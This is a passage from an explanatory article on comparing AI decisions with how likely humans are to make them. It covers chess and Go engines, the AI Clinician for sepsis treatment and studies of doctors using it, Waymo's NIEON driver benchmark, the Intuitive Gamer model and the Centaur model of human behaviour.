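| Human-likelihood figure | none, if the move is known | choosing the reference class | how rare the move is among people |

This research takes little computing time but relies heavily on expert labour. Jenner and colleagues ran all their experiments in about a day on a fast graphics processor, and Cruz needed two days on an ordinary consumer one. McGrath and colleagues used concepts that chess programmers had already turned into code, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author. Schut and colleagues needed grandmasters to find out whether their concepts were useful. In a game with fewer experts and less existing software, researchers would have to do more of this work from scratch.

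Researchers need access to a network to change its activations. Leela's network is free to download, but only DeepMind can decide who examines the original AlphaGo. Someone who has only the record of the 2016 match cannot patch the network that chose move 37, but can still calculate a new estimate of how likely a human would be to play that move.

Once a human move model has been trained, it can estimate in a fraction of a second how likely a human would be to play any move, whether the move came from Leela, Stockfish or a private program. That makes it practical for a live broadcast or for reviewing hundreds of games. Training the model is expensive, but its developers do it only once. By contrast, an account of how Leela found the knight sacrifice on g6 may not apply to its next move, and the researchers may have to repeat much of the work after the next version of the network appears.

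## Can the method be used outside board games?

A doctor might want to know how often other doctors would choose the treatment a program recommends, and a passenger might wonder whether a human driver would have swerved as the car did. These likelihoods are harder to estimate than those for chess or Go moves, because board games have four features that rarely occur together elsewhere.

| What board games supply | Why the figure needs it |
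|---|---|
| A fully recorded situation | The model must know what the person was responding to |
| A short list of actions | Each action needs its own probability |
| Millions of human decisions | Rare actions appear only in large collections |
| A trusted evaluation | A rare action may be a discovery or a blunder |

### How the AI Clinician learned from doctors' records

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the right balance between the two is still debated.

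In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced a program that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. They used records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, keeping 80% for training, and divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps. A clustering program assigned each step to one of 750 states based on the patient's measurements. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions.

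In this form, the doctors' policy is a set of frequencies:

p_H(a|s) = (times doctors gave treatment a in state s) / (times patients were in state s).

To estimate how well each treatment had worked, the researchers replayed the patients' histories and repeatedly adjusted its value, Q:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α · (r + 0.99 · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)).

Here r is +100 if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died, and 0 before the outcome is known. Q(s′,a′) is the value of what the doctors did next, and α sets the size of each adjustment. A separate calculation then found the treatment with the best expected outcome in each state.

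The list of actions is short enough, but there are few records for each state. The training data contain at most about 246,000 four-hour steps, or 328 per state on average, so a treatment that doctors choose once in 10,000 times would usually be missing from a given state's records. Komorowski and colleagues also limited the program to treatments that doctors had given at least five times in the same state. This limit uses human frequencies as a safety check, like the list of likely orders in Diplomacy, and it prevents the program from recommending a treatment as unusual as move 37.

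The doctors' treatment decisions served as a benchmark for the AI Clinician, which on average recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In test records from other American hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the program's policy.

Such averages give little information about one patient. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time, probably because standard practice is to give several litres of fluid first. Starting a vasopressor can therefore be rare overall but routine for a patient whose blood pressure stays low after that fluid, so the choice of reference class matters, as it does in chess.

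### An evaluation that depends on human probabilities

A new chess engine can prove its strength by playing games. Komorowski and colleagues could not safely test their program by letting it treat patients, so they estimated its results from patients whom doctors had already treated. Their method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the program would have. A patient's weight is proportional to the product, over all the time steps, of

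π(a|s) / p_H(a|s),

where π is the program's policy and a is the treatment the doctors gave.

Suppose two patients each received the program's preferred treatment for six steps in a row. If doctors chose that treatment 50% of the time for the first patient and 10% for the second, the second patient counts 15,625 (5^6) times as much in the evaluation. If the true rate for the second patient was 20%, that patient's weight is 64 times too large. Poorly calibrated human probabilities therefore distort the evaluation, and a few patients with unusual treatments can dominate the result.

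The doctors' policy scored 56.9 by this method and the program's scored 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to the program's recommendations. Neither result shows that following the program would have saved lives, since doctors may have given different doses when patients were already doing badly.

### What the records leave out

Doctors can respond to things missing from the records, such as how a patient looks or what a scan shows. Komorowski and colleagues accept that their data only partly represent a patient's true condition. They also note that the program had some laboratory results before the doctors would have seen them.

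If information is missing, an estimate of how likely a human would be to choose a treatment can be badly wrong for a particular patient. Suppose doctors give extra fluid to 90% of patients with clear lungs but only 5% of patients who already have fluid in their lungs. If one patient in five has fluid in the lungs but the records don't show which ones, the model's estimate will be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5%, or 73%, for everyone. A doctor treating a patient with fluid in the lungs would see 73% when the relevant figure was 5%.

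The same gap can distort the estimated value of a treatment. If doctors withhold fluid mainly from patients with a complication that the records don't show, withholding fluid will look dangerous in the data even when it was the right decision.

### Showing doctors what other doctors chose

In medicine, the closest thing to a human-likelihood explanation is in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to make decisions about four patients. They chose cases where the program disagreed with the most common choice in the records.

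One display ranked five treatments by the program's score and coloured each bar by how often clinicians had given that treatment to similar patients. The Maia project's analysis site similarly pairs evaluations with human frequencies for chess moves.

Clinicians found the recommendations more useful with an explanatory display than with text alone, but the displays did not appear to change how often they followed the advice. The study cannot show what the frequencies contributed, because the display that included them always came last and also introduced the alternative treatments and their scores.

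In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed doctors information about human prescribing separately from the program's advice. Each of 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses for 16 cases, the first four for practice. For some cases, they saw the range of doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state. For others, they saw the AI Clinician's recommendation, with or without a list of the measurements that had most influenced how it classified the patient.

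| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor dose (µg per kg per minute) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | no |
| Program's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 | yes |
| Recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | yes |

The shifts are relative to doctors who saw only the patient's data. The difference between 70 and 90 is small compared with the standard deviations of 86 and 83, so this is weak evidence that the program influenced doctors more than their colleagues did.

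No doctor saw the other doctors' doses and the program's recommendation together. When asked how useful that combination would be, trainees rated it 2.98 out of 5 on average and senior doctors 2.39. Both groups had rated the program's explanations lower, at 2.22 and 1.97. These ratings suggest some interest in a combined display, but doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict whether they followed the explained advice.

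No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the combination, though one used a program that could have supplied the numbers. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer program that finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by the treatment given and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. The number of cases in each group is already a rough estimate, in steps of 1%, of how likely a human would be to choose that treatment. But the 228 physicians in the trial saw treatments selected by predicted risk of death, presented as one recommendation, several options to consider or options to avoid.

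The trial also shows how hard it is to find a trusted evaluation. In hospital records, the program's policy scored better than the doctors' overall, but that advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. For six complex cases, the researchers asked five sepsis experts to rate every treatment. Physicians without advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time. Always following the program's single recommendation would have lowered that to 31.8%, but physicians who saw the recommendation and could depart from it chose a top-rated treatment 56.3% of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment.

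The researchers' case descriptions gave the physicians the data the program used, along with examination and imaging findings from discharge notes that the program lacked. Even so, physicians without advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case. When decisions vary this much, a treatment can have a low human-likelihood figure without being strange.

### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

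Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, compares its software with a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company makes this comparison for emergencies that another road user starts, such as a car cutting across the taxi's path.

NIEON first simulates how long an attentive person takes to respond:

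response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to develop. Researchers fitted the formula to data from human drivers who were looking at the road. Waymo can make the standard stricter by lowering the intercept, which is roughly like choosing drivers who react faster. With an invented intercept of 0.5 seconds, a slope of 0.6 and a ramp-up time of 1 second, the response takes 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1 seconds. Lowering the intercept to 0.3 saves 0.2 seconds, or 3 metres of travel at 54 km/h. Waymo uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

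The model then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever works best. Waymo's software passes if it has no more collisions or serious injury events than NIEON within each group of related scenarios. Waymo uses NIEON as a collision avoidance benchmark and as part of a safety check, but did not build it to explain a car's individual actions.

In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to another's surprising action. This result, from Waymo's own research, shows that NIEON is a demanding standard. It does not mean that Waymo's software prevents 84% of injuries, or that ordinary drivers would do as well as NIEON. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real driver matches it, because everyone looks away from the road at times.

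NIEON also chooses its manoeuvre with hindsight, whereas a person has to decide which way to swerve before knowing the result. If swerving left works best, the model swerves left, even if only one driver in 50 would have done so. To explain a swerve by how likely a human would be to make it, researchers would need a model of how often drivers choose each manoeuvre.

Driving falls short of the conditions in other ways. Sensors record the road in detail, but not what a person would have noticed. Steering and braking vary continuously, so a developer would have to decide which actions count as the same. Crash records often lack details of the seconds before impact, so Waymo also uses video and sensor recordings of crashes and near-crashes. Evaluation is the strongest part of the comparison because a collision is easier to identify than a good sepsis treatment, but injury estimates still depend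 on the simulation.

### Predicting moves in games people have never played

A model can sometimes use assumptions about how people think instead of a large collection of past decisions. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 two-player grid games for *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. Most were variations on noughts and crosses with different boards, winning lines or numbers of moves per turn.

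Their model, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It gives each legal move a value:

V(s,a) = U_self(s,a) + U_opp(s,a) + U_aux(s,a).

The first term rewards progress towards the player's own line, the second rewards blocking the opponent, and the third favours the centre of the board. The program converts these values into probabilities with an exponential formula like the one policy networks use.

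The researchers tested the Intuitive Gamer model by having 302 people play 40 of the new games and ordinary noughts and crosses, with one round per game. They compared its predictions of 9,892 moves with those of a random player and an "Expert Gamer", which looks about five moves ahead and evaluates positions in a more sophisticated way. The Intuitive Gamer's average log-likelihood per move was 0.51 higher than the expert's and 0.68 higher than the random player's. If these are natural logarithms, it typically gave the human's move about 1.7 times the probability that the expert did and twice the probability that the random player did. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the three models to each game, the Intuitive Gamer made the largest contribution in 37 of the 41 games.

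It did worse in games where completing a line loses. Late in a game, models that looked further ahead predicted moves about as well, perhaps because people think harder when fewer moves remain.

Another group watched recordings of these games and distributed five clicks among the squares to show where the player should move next. The Intuitive Gamer matched their answers better than the other models across 249 positions. This experiment suggests a direct way to estimate how likely a human is to make a choice when no records exist. However, it cannot measure very rare choices, because roughly 22 people judged each position and one click was about 1% of the total. People asked where somebody *should* move may also give advice instead of a prediction.

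The Intuitive Gamer can assign much smaller probabilities, but these depend heavily on its formula. Without further scaling, the formula makes a move 10,000 times less likely than another if its value is 9.2 lower, even if no one has checked how often people play such moves.

Collins and colleagues offer the model as an explanation of people's thinking, not of a machine's moves, but it could still add to an explanation that gives only a percentage. In some positions, the Expert Gamer strongly favours moves that beginners find counter-intuitive. If the Intuitive Gamer gives such a move a low probability, a teacher could check whether beginners miss it because its benefit appears only several moves later.

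These games have recorded positions, short lists of actions and, for 78 of the 121, an exact expected result under perfect play. The model works without data on millions of human decisions because its designers already knew what generally matters in line-making games. Collins and colleagues leave open whether similar rules would work for chess or Go. A model of hospital treatment would need entirely different rules.

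### Can one model predict human choices in general?

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) proposed a much broader model of human behaviour. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on Psych-101, a collection of human behavioural data. Centaur performed very well on the tests its creators designed and predicted decisions by some participants in the test data. Its creators consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

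*Not Even Wrong (2025)* rejects that claim, arguing that Centaur proposes no mechanism for human thought. It adds that such a model could learn almost any data with statistical regularities, including data that people did not produce. On this view, Centaur is on the way to becoming a general model of behaviour but does not model cognition.

This criticism matters less when Centaur is used to estimate how likely a human would be to make a given choice. Maia's estimates can be useful even though Maia does not reproduce a chess player's thoughts. But the lack of a mechanism matters when a user moves to a new kind of decision. The Intuitive Gamer has stated rules, so researchers can ask whether people would plausibly follow them in a new game. Centaur's good predictions in familiar experiments tell researchers much less about where it will fail.

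Binz and colleagues use Centaur's predictions as evidence for a theory of human cognition, not to explain a machine's actions, benchmark machines or check their safety. To estimate how many doctors would give a vasopressor, a hospital using Centaur would have to describe the patient in words, and the description could omit the same examination findings that are missing from the records. The hospital would also need to compare the predictions with decisions by doctors who had seen the patients, because success in psychology experiments is little evidence of accuracy in intensive care.
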